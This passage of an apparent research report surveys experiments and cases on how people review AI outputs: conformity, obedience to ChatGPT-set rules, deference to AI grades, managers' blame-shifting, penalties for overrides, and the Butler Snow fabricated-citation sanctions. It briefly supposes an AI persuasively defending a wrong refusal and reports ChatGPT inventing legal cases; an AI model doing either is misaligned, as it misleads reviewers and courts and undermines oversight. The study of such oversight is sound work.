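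An AI system can also change people's minds by giving reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people considered moral dilemmas after seeing the views of a human majority, an AI that gave short answers or an AI that explained its choices. The AI that explained its choices swayed people about as much as the human majority did, though apparently through a different mechanism. Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so nobody can count these changes of mind as errors. A reviewer who reads an AI's persuasive explanation for a wrong refusal may come to agree with it without feeling any pressure.

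### Obeying a rule set by ChatGPT

A reviewer may also follow an AI system because he treats its output as an instruction. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey a pointless rule more readily when it comes from a human than from ChatGPT. They recruited 977 Americans online and showed each one 20 coins worth ten cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button, and the participant kept the rest.

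Researchers gave participants a rule that they should wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the rest that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. The rule was followed by 64.3% of the ChatGPT group and 63.9% of the other group. With samples of this size, the true difference could be about six percentage points in either direction, but a large difference is unlikely.

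Participants followed ChatGPT's rule as often as the human's, although they felt less close to ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and to other users at 5.7. They trusted the two almost equally, at slightly below the middle of the scale. Participants who felt closer to whoever had set their rule, human or AI, also adjusted their behaviour more to what they thought others did or approved of.

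The equal rates show that ChatGPT had about as much authority as a stranger on the internet, who has very little, but not how it would compare with a boss. Participants may not have been obeying ChatGPT or the stranger, because the rule appeared in the researchers' own instructions regardless of who was said to have chosen it. In earlier experiments with the same coins, 58% of people followed a rule that came from the experimenter.

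Following this rule also differs from approving a wrong answer. Participants knew exactly what they would lose by obeying and had no error to find, so neither inattention nor trust in anyone's expertise explains why they waited. The experiment shows that many people will follow an instruction without a practical reason to, and that it makes little difference whether a machine wrote it. An office that presents an AI system's output as the default procedure may get the same kind of compliance from its reviewers.

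### Teachers and harsh grades

Researchers can test whether people check work differently when they think a machine produced it by showing everyone the same flawed work and changing only who supposedly produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise and was told that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given it 5 out of 10. The teachers then graded it themselves.

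The grade of 5 was always wrong. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. To find the error, teachers had to do little more than count the correct answers.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points from it if they thought an AI had. The researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and location and found a difference of 0.30 points, which is where their 22% figure comes from. The raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, whether it was attributed to a colleague or an AI made no statistically significant difference.

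The confidence interval for the lenient result runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade to 0.41 points further from it, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

The wrong grade affected teachers more than the label saying who had given it. Teachers left a large part of the three-point error in place whether the 5 was attributed to a person or a machine. Some may have thought that a fair grade should reflect more than the number of correct answers, and the study had no group who graded the exercise without seeing the 5, so the 5 may not explain all of the remaining error. But an experiment that only compared the two labels would miss the possibility that reviewers move towards any earlier grade, whoever or whatever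 gave it.

Politeness is an unlikely explanation for the extra deference to the AI. Teachers corrected a colleague's harsh grade more than the AI's, but worry about giving offence would have made them correct it less, since only the colleague might be offended. Pressure from a boss who liked the AI system is also an unlikely cause, because nobody else in the school would see the teachers' answers.

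The remaining explanations are trust and inattention. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence that trust explains the effect is mixed. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label made teachers see the harsh grader as more able, and that this accounted for 73% of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both scenarios, though by less when the grade was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with their first claim. They attribute 47% of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as responsible for its decisions. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the ratings overlap.

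The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grades, so some may have given ratings that justified those grades. General enthusiasm for AI can't be the whole explanation either, because teachers' average willingness to let AI grade students was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. People can apparently dislike the idea of AI grading and still leave more of an AI's error in place.

The extra deference to harsh AI grades appeared mainly among teachers who were younger than 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that the staff who are most comfortable with AI will be the best at correcting it.

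### Managers and "AI employees"

Some companies now give a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its chart. Some of these managers then took part in an experiment that tested whether calling an AI system an employee changes how carefully people check its work.

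Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. The documents were identical across three groups of managers, but the researchers gave each group a different account of who drafted them. They told the first group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, the second that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

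Across all the managers, the label had no detectable effect on how well they checked. The well-known result, that managers caught about 16% fewer errors when the AI was called an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool", applies only to those whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports this figure from the version of the study published in July 2026. The researchers' March 2026 draft gives the same figure and is the source of the more detailed figures below.

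| | No AI agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Managers who asked for a second review | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Share of responsibility managers gave themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

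The 16% refers to a score called F1, which combines the share of errors that a manager caught (*R*) with the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors (*P*):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who flagged every line would catch every error but still get a low F1 score. In the subgroup, the average F1 was 0.44 with the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 lower with the "AI employee" label.

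This result is less certain than the headlines suggest. Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 came back for the experiment, 813 passed an attention check and 713 submitted documents that the researchers could score. If 23% of those 713 had AI agents on the chart, only about 55 managers in the subgroup saw each label. The effect of the label on F1 differed between the two kinds of organisation by 0.084, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be very small. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for further review, confidence, preferences about governance and attitudes to AI as outcomes. With this many outcomes, some will differ by chance in one subgroup or another.

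Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but not whether a manager's organisation listed AI agents on its organisation chart. Organisations that did were more often very large, and their managers in the survey were more often junior. The researchers looked for the same pattern by company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI and didn't find it. This makes those explanations less likely, but the organisations could differ in other ways, such as how well their AI agents work.

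Trust learned from experience with AI employees is a poor explanation for the managers' behavior. It might have led them to read ALEX-3's drafts less closely, but it should also have made them see less need for a second review, and they asked for one much more often. "It’s not that they necessarily think it’s so good," Wiles told HCAMag. Discomfort with contradicting ALEX-3 is also a poor explanation, because the managers outranked it and had no reason to be afraid.

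Wiles suggests that the managers felt less responsible. In a New York Times interview, reprinted by The Star as *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she speculated that managers could blame an AI employee's mistakes on the technical team or on the executives who had wanted the AI employee. The managers' answers about responsibility fit this explanation, as do some of the researchers' interviews. One manager said of an AI system's mistake, "it’s not on you as a human, it’s on the technology." Krass says in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that another manager, who worked with an agent named Kevin, described people asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

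These managers resemble the residents who told themselves that a bad decision belonged to the consultant, except that the managers shifted responsibility to a supposed subordinate. They also relaxed when the work seemed to belong to someone else, as people do in social loafing. But the researchers found no similar fall in error detection when managers thought that a human employee named Alex had written the drafts, although that work also belonged to someone else. Wiles's explanation is that managers expect to answer for mistakes made by people on their team or by a tool they chose to use, but not by an AI employee that the organisation has given them.

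This may also explain why the AI label affected the Greek teachers more than most of the managers. The teachers saw a grade that another person or an AI had already given. The managers in the "AI tool" group were told they had used the tool themselves, so the draft was partly their own work. Checking a grade also differs from searching a budget for unmarked errors, and managers with 20 minutes for five documents may have missed most errors for reasons unrelated to the draft's author.

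The requests for a second review may have been sensible rather than attempts to shift responsibility. The researchers rewarded requests from managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised requests from those who had caught more. As the average manager caught well under half, asking was usually the right choice. In the subgroup, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who thought they were checking a tool's. They may have asked for help because they knew they had checked badly. At the insurance company, a handler who asked for a second review would protect the customer only if the next reviewer read the policy instead of assuming that the handler had.

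## Experiments in which a manager or evaluator judges the reviewer

Most of the people in those experiments checked an AI system's output without anyone judging them for it, though Liel and Zalmanson found that some felt uncomfortable contradicting the AI itself. At work, a manager may see whether a reviewer accepted or rejected the AI's answer, and may consider this when deciding the reviewer's bonus or whether to keep him on. Experimenters who added a manager or evaluator found that this person can push a reviewer towards the AI's answer or away from it.

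### Managers who paid less for overrides

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, studied managers in the laboratory. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, a model recommended a decision, and a decision-maker either followed the recommendation or used his own judgment. A manager then chose the decision-maker's bonus. The researchers varied whether managers could see all the recommendations, only one or none.

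Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision-makers who departed from the AI's advice, even when they had useful information and got a better result by departing. Fear of this penalty made decision-makers follow the AI against their own better information, which made their decisions worse. The finding led to headlines such as Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* (2025). But the press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the bonuses, so the penalty could have been anything from a few cents to most of a participant's pay.

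Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* reports that managers were especially likely to penalise an override when the decision ended badly. A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, but decisions that follow the AI also end badly sometimes. If a manager attributes those to bad luck but failed overrides to bad judgment, a decision-maker who wants to protect his bonus has an incentive to follow the AI even when he thinks it is probably wrong.

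*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, builds this asymmetry into a mathematical model. In the model, a person who makes a mistake after departing from a recommendation suffers extra personal consequences, perhaps because the departure triggers an audit or a backlash. A doctor might therefore order a test mainly because the algorithm recommended it, for fear of going against its advice and missing a serious illness.

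A simplified version shows how much difference the extra cost could make. Let *k* be the probability that the AI's answer is right and *p* the probability that the reviewer's own answer is right. Any mistake costs the reviewer *L*, and a mistake after an override costs him an additional *B* in blame. Following the AI costs him (1 − *k*) × *L* on average, and overriding it costs him (1 − *p*) × (*L* + *B*), so he comes out ahead by overriding only if

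*p* > 1 − (1 − *k*) × *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If the AI is right 85% of the time and overriding it brings no extra blame, a claims handler should override it when he is more than 85% sure of his own answer. If blame makes a wrong override twice as bad for him as wrongly accepting the AI's answer, he needs to be more than 92.5% sure. He would then let the letter go out even if he were 90% sure that the AI had misread the flood clause.

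A manager often can't see what the decision-maker knew, so an override based on good information looks much like one based on a hunch. The managers in the experiment therefore weren't necessarily hostile to human judgment. Gaskell reports that Kremer and colleagues suggest organisations help managers examine the reasons for an override as well as its result. They also suspect that some managers prefer the algorithm's decisions because this protects the managers from blame.

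### Workers who used AI less when an evaluator could see it

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) found pressure in the opposite direction. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 Americans through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them $10 each for a half-hour job. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bird, boat and oven. After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if it was different. The instructions said, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

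An HR specialist would then score each worker, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job for $20. Almog randomly assigned a third of the workers to a group in which the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI help. Workers who believed the specialist would follow these instructions had no reason to switch less often just because the specialist could see it.

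| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw switches |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Pictures on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which workers switched | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 pictures, this comes to about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes per worker. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy is about 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance but may be small.

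These workers accepted fewer of the AI's answers, but apparently not because they were checking more carefully. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer without a detectable gain in accuracy, and they didn't get better at recognising which of the AI's answers to reject. Almog tested this with a simulation that randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose switches were private. The accuracy those workers gained from the AI's help fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that these workers gained, so the extra overrides were about as good as random ones.

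Workers rejected too many of the AI's answers even when no one was watching. A worker who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have been right 85% of the time, well above the average in either group. Only 24.7% of the workers with private switches were more accurate than the AI, compared with 18.5% of the others.

The order of the steps may have contributed to this result. Almog's workers committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so every switch left a record that they had changed their minds. The insurer's claims handler, by contrast, reads the AI's draft first. If he accepts it, nobody can tell whether he would have written something different, while overriding it attracts attention. Having reviewers write down their own answers first is a sensible way to stop them from copying the AI, but Almog's result suggests that it could make them stick to wrong answers if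 a manager can see both versions.

### Why reassurance didn't help

Half of the workers whose switches were visible also got a reassuring message saying that the HR specialist knew they had been carefully screened and had a good record on Upwork. Almog expected this to make them less worried about how their use of AI would look. But they switched 4.6 percentage points less often than workers with private switches, while workers with visible switches and no reassurance switched 4.0 points less often.

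The difference between 4.6 and 4.0 could easily be chance, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a benefit about half as large as the original fall. Workers often commented that the message raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. The message also included praise for their past work but no statement that the specialist approved of switching. A manager who wants people to accept good advice may have more success by telling them that directly.

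Workers may also care about their image when no job depends on it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog ran a 50-round picture task on Prolific, a research recruitment website. Participants' pay did not depend on what others thought of them. Almog (2025) reports in an earlier draft of *Barriers to AI Adoption* that they still accepted fewer of the AI's recommendations because of how they might look, which reduced their chances of earning a bonus for accuracy.

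### What people hold against AI users

Almog also investigated what the Upwork workers feared. After the task, they chose one compliment to appear in the public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would not mention AI use, 57.3% wanted it to say that they worked hard, 30.8% that they were skilled and 11.9% that they had confidence in their own judgment. Among workers who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence.

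This is consistent with a fear of seeming unable to think for oneself. But Almog had reminded the workers in that group that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, and had suggested that the right compliment could help. The reminder may have created some of the worry the exercise was meant to measure. Effort also remained the most popular choice, at 48.7%.

The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from one another. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 to score 20 profiles of other workers. Each profile showed a worker's accuracy and how often that worker had switched. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with someone they scored highly, and they earned 25 cents for each of that person's correct answers, so they had a financial reason to favor accuracy. On average, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by 1 point, and each extra point of switching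 lowered it by 0.36. At those rates, a worker who was right 80% of the time and switched on 10% of pictures would outscore one who was right 90% of the time and switched on 50%.

Some of this penalty may have been a reasonable guess about skill. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less often probably gave better first answers. But the evaluators were choosing partners for a task in which everyone had the AI's help. A worker who relies heavily on an AI that is right 85% of the time should stay about 85% accurate, so giving up ten points of accuracy for a more independent partner looks like a poor choice.

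Professionals may judge each other in a similar way. Almog cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and rated those who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) also found experimental evidence that people think less of colleagues who use AI. These studies are about using AI at all, rather than accepting a particular recommendation from a system the employer provides. A doctor who consults a chatbot has chosen to get help, whereas the insurer's handler has no choice about receiving the draft. People seem to know about the stigma, since Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) found that respondents under-reported their AI use even in a university survey.

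A worker can respond to this stigma rationally and still make worse decisions. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which workers make forecasts using their own information and an algorithm's. Unskilled workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but following it can reveal that they have little to add, so they sometimes override it to look skilled. Teaching these workers how accurate the algorithm is wouldn't solve the problem, because they already know and have no irrational dislike of algorithms.

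### Who gets the blame for a mistake

An observer may care more about whose fault a mistake was than about the reviewer's independence. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews experiments that give people reasons both to shift blame to an AI system and to avoid using one. Feier and colleagues (2022) found that people were treated more leniently after a bad result if they had delegated the task to a machine than if they had failed at it themselves. Delegating to another person gave them no comparable protection, so people have a reason to let the machine decide. However, Allen and Choudhury (2022) found that experienced workers were more reluctant to use an algorithm because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice.

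These results are compatible if the experienced workers expected to answer for the algorithm's mistakes and the delegators did not. Irlenbusch suggests that an expert's reluctance can be a rational response to being responsible for a system he doesn't fully control. The insurer's handler is in this position if the company's rules make him responsible for every letter he approves, including those he didn't draft.

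A manager could hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake that the reviewer considers the AI system's fault. In experiments on teams whose two members shared moral responsibility for a mistake, people held a human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, although both kinds of team did identical work. This seems to conflict with the finding that managers gave themselves less responsibility when they checked the work of an "AI employee", but those managers were judging themselves and had an obvious motive to be lenient.

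### How observers produce too few overrides or too many

Kremer's managers and Almog's evaluators both penalised people for something other than the quality of their decisions, but they penalised opposite behaviour. Kremer's managers were paying for individual decisions, and an override made the decision-maker personally responsible for a bad result. Almog's specialist was choosing whom to rehire, so each switch could suggest that the worker's own judgment was poor. The most plausible explanation is that people move towards whatever they think the observer values.

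Almog's model expresses this as a change in how sure a worker needs to be before rejecting the AI's answer. With nobody watching, the worker compares *p* with *k* and keeps the answer that is more likely to be right. If the evaluator subtracts λ points of accuracy for each point of reliance on AI, the worker gets the best score by keeping the original answer whenever

*p* > *k* − λ.

The model is simplified in that the worker compares the two probabilities without considering whether the disagreement itself is evidence about either answer. The table uses an AI that is right 85% of the time.

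| What the reviewer expects from the observer | Overrides the AI when more than this sure |
|---|---|
| Only accuracy counts | 85% |
| A failed override costs twice as much as any other mistake | 92.5% |
| Reliance on AI costs 0.36 points, as Almog's evaluators scored it | 49% |

Almog's workers didn't go nearly as far as the last row implies. Perhaps they expected a smaller penalty or partly believed the instruction that only accuracy mattered.

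In this model, pressure in either direction makes decisions worse by moving a person away from the best threshold, but real workers may not start there. Those whose switches were private rejected the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements, though they would have done better on average by never rejecting it. A manager who punished overrides might have made them more accurate, but for the wrong reason. Irlenbusch also cites an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2026) in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed, so an observer who rewards results can also increase reliance.

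There are signs of the same tendency outside the laboratory. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's recommendations about which products shops should stock. When they overrode it for company-owned shops, they reduced the recommended stock 7% of the time. For independent shops, whose owners preferred to stock less, they did so 37% of the time. The managers often turned down products that would probably have sold. Independent shops may differ from company shops in other ways, but it's hard to see why the model would overestimate their demand so much more often.

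*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission study of hiring and lending decisions, included interviews and workshops. Participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Elected judges face a much larger audience. Almog notes that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when public scrutiny increased. But scrutiny increased as elections approached, so the judges also had more to lose, and the study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of wanting to keep the job. A recommendation can also protect judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the person commits a crime.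 *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases, although some or all of that increase could also have come from judges who found the advice persuasive.

A more direct test would give all reviewers the same task, with the same AI and the same errors, and randomly assign what they are told about their manager. Some would hear that she admires people who trust the new system, and others that she admires people who think for themselves. If the first group overrode the AI too little and the second too much, differences between laboratories could no longer explain the contrast between Kremer's result and Almog's.

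### Whether overrides improve decisions

A company might have reason to welcome pressure against overrides if its reviewers usually make decisions worse. The best evidence that reviewers do this comes from bail hearings, in which American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new statistical methods to address this.

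*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a software tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues (2026), who found that full automation worked better than combining AI with human evaluators, because the evaluators ignored the AI and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

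This evidence is a good reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of careful oversight, but it doesn't show that people should stop overriding. The remaining 10% of the judges in Angelova's study outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, so they evidently had knowledge the algorithm lacked. FM magazine reports that managers' discretion improved forecasts when the model had little historical data or conditions were especially uncertain. Irlenbusch cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information.

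Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a software fault to study whether reviewers could recognise a machine's mistakes in ordinary work. Staff on a child maltreatment hotline used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate, and the fault made some scores wrong. The staff's decisions moved closer to the algorithm's recommendations after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, so they were noticing at least some of the errors.

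A good check therefore consists of *selective disagreement*, which means overriding an AI system much more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes the same ideal, in which the person monitoring an algorithm intervenes in erroneous or discriminatory decisions and leaves correct and fair ones alone. Suppose that every decision has two possible answers and that all mistakes do equal harm. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer overrides and *f* the share of right answers that he overrides. His review changes the share of correct decisions by

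*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, or the company would do better without his review. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 decisions, 100 of which the AI gets wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
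| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides 100 answers at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Selective, with no pressure | 60 | 40 | 920 |
| Selective, but too afraid to make half of those overrides | 30 | 20 | 910 |
| Selective, plus 90 random overrides to look independent | 64 | 126 | 838 |

The selective reviewer and the random one both override 100 answers, so a manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell them apart. Showing off does more damage than fear in this example because the AI is usually right, so a random override usually replaces a correct answer. If the AI were wrong more often than right, random overrides would help.

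The calculation applies to overrides that take effect immediately. Asking a manager to look at a letter again takes only a few minutes, so a handler should raise many doubts that wouldn't justify an override, as should a junior doctor who doubts a senior's order. Angelova's result is a reason to be careful about letting one person overrule an algorithm on a hunch, but a much weaker reason to discourage people from pointing out possible errors to someone who will examine them.

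Reviewers can also disagree with an algorithm selectively, for the wrong reasons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, warn that officials may follow algorithmic advice when it matches their stereotypes and disregard it when it doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from an algorithm's advice in criminal sentencing. Some of these characteristics could be relevant to sentencing, but a reviewer who mainly overrides lenient recommendations for one racial group isn't catching the algorithm's errors.

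Reviewers may have trouble finding out which kind they are. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) reports research showing that people's work context can keep them from learning whether a machine decides better than they do. For example, if the insurer's handler overrides a refusal and pays the claim, he may never learn whether the refusal would have survived an appeal. Seeded errors can give him some of this feedback, if the tester also counts how many correct letters the handler rejects.

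## Court records, investigations and interviews from workplaces that use AI

Workplace cases can reveal pressures that a half-hour job on Upwork can't, because the people involved have real bosses and careers to protect. But nobody planted the errors, as experimenters do, so it is harder to know which answers were wrong. How far to trust a case depends partly on its source. A *finding* is a judge's conclusion about what happened, after considering the evidence. An *allegation* is a claim that one side in a lawsuit has yet to prove. A personal account is one person's recollection, often with no reply from the other people involved.

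### A partner's invented citations

The best-documented case is Johnson v. Dunn. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system, alleging that he had not been kept safe from repeated stabbings. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false citations from ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, the cases either didn't exist or didn't support the lawyers' point. In the *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), Judge Anna Manasco explained how the false citations ended up in the motions.

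William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his two supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves wanted more support for two arguments, so he asked ChatGPT for cases and added them to the drafts without looking them up. Cranford tidied the text, signed both motions and filed them.

| Lawyer | Position | Knew about ChatGPT | What he checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Partner and deputy leader of the group | Yes | None of the citations he added |
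| Cranford | Supervised by Reeves and Lunsford | No | Grammar and typing errors |
| Lunsford | Partner and leader of the group | No | Nothing in the first motion, mainly the facts and headings in the second |

Cranford told the court that he did "not typically check citations" that Reeves or Lunsford had added. He did usually check their changes against the facts of the case, which he tended to know better than they did. Lunsford said he wouldn't have expected Cranford to check a senior lawyer's citations, because everyone in the group understood that whoever added a citation was responsible for its accuracy. Lunsford approved the second motion within about fifteen minutes. He said he had read it less closely because Reeves had already reviewed it.

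Three lawyers could have caught the error, but each relied on someone else. This resembles the social loafing in Cymek's experiments, but rank also determined whose work was checked. Cranford's supervisors routinely reviewed his drafts, while nobody beneath them reviewed what they added.

Whether Cranford was afraid to check is less clear. Nobody testified that he was, and Manasco attributed his conduct to indifference. In the formula, this was a failure to notice (*d*), because Cranford never had a doubt to raise or suppress. But testimony at a sanctions hearing is poor evidence about fear. Cranford was speaking in front of both supervisors and his employer's lawyers, and blaming the partners would have been risky even if it was fair.

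Cranford trusted the citations because he thought they came from Reeves, a partner, so this was not automation bias on his part. It was Reeves who had trusted ChatGPT. A warning about AI would have done little for Cranford unless it had also prompted him to ask where Reeves got the citations.

Lunsford had some reason to trust Reeves. He said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without checking it. Manasco gave this little weight because Lunsford had described no procedure that would have alerted him to an unchecked citation. However, Butler Snow then paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the lawyers' earlier work. A team of 28 lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

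That is reassuring about the lawyers' work in general, but less so about the citations that supervisors added late. Lunsford called these additions rare in his written statement, but at the hearing he spoke of "a lot of occasions" when he or Reeves would fill a gap with authority from an earlier document. In any case, looking up five cases takes a few minutes, and Manasco concluded that even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

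Johnson's lawyers did look for the cases, couldn't find them, and told the court. They had good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's motion and no need to stay on good terms with Reeves. Manasco then ran her own searches and couldn't find the cases either.

The judge found that the conduct of all three Butler Snow lawyers was tantamount to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their own firm. She didn't fine them because she thought there wouldn't be so many cases like this if fines deterred the conduct. Cranford got the same penalties as Reeves even though he hadn't known ChatGPT was used, because he had signed the motions without trying to confirm that they were true.

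Manasco released the firm without sanction, partly because it had warned its lawyers early. Since June 2023, its policy had required lawyers to get written permission before using tools such as ChatGPT for legal research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the restrictions and hadn't complied.

The policy depended on the person using the AI to obey it. If a partner ignored it, the next safeguard was a subordinate who didn't usually check partners' work. Butler Snow's general counsel told the court that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The firm also promised a new procedure for checking every legal authority before filing. Such a rule makes it less awkward for a junior lawyer to look up a partner's citations, because everybody has to do it.

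### Targets at naviHealth

The Butler Snow lawyers admitted what they had done, but the two sides in the lawsuit over naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, disagree about almost everything relevant to this report. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care, for example in a nursing home, a patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the program compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones.

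The news outlet STAT investigated the program in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's summary of that reporting in *Minnesota judge*, internal documents showed that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the projections, even when a patient needs more care.

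A 1% target could be extremely strict or just tight, depending on whether it applies to each patient or to an employee's average. For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. An employee who had to meet that target for every patient would have almost no discretion. If it applied to the average of 100 such patients, she would have 17 extra days to share among them. She could help one or two patients who were recovering slowly, but after that she would have to offset each extra day by discharging another patient early.

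Suppose that the allegations are true, and that a naviHealth care coordinator learns from a nursing home that a patient still can't get out of bed unaided. This important fact may not have been in the data. But her manager will judge her by how closely she keeps to the prediction. If she recommends a longer stay, she risks her job, a much harsher penalty than the smaller bonuses that Kremer's managers gave for overrides. She could still notice that the prediction was wrong, but the pressure would discourage her from saying so.

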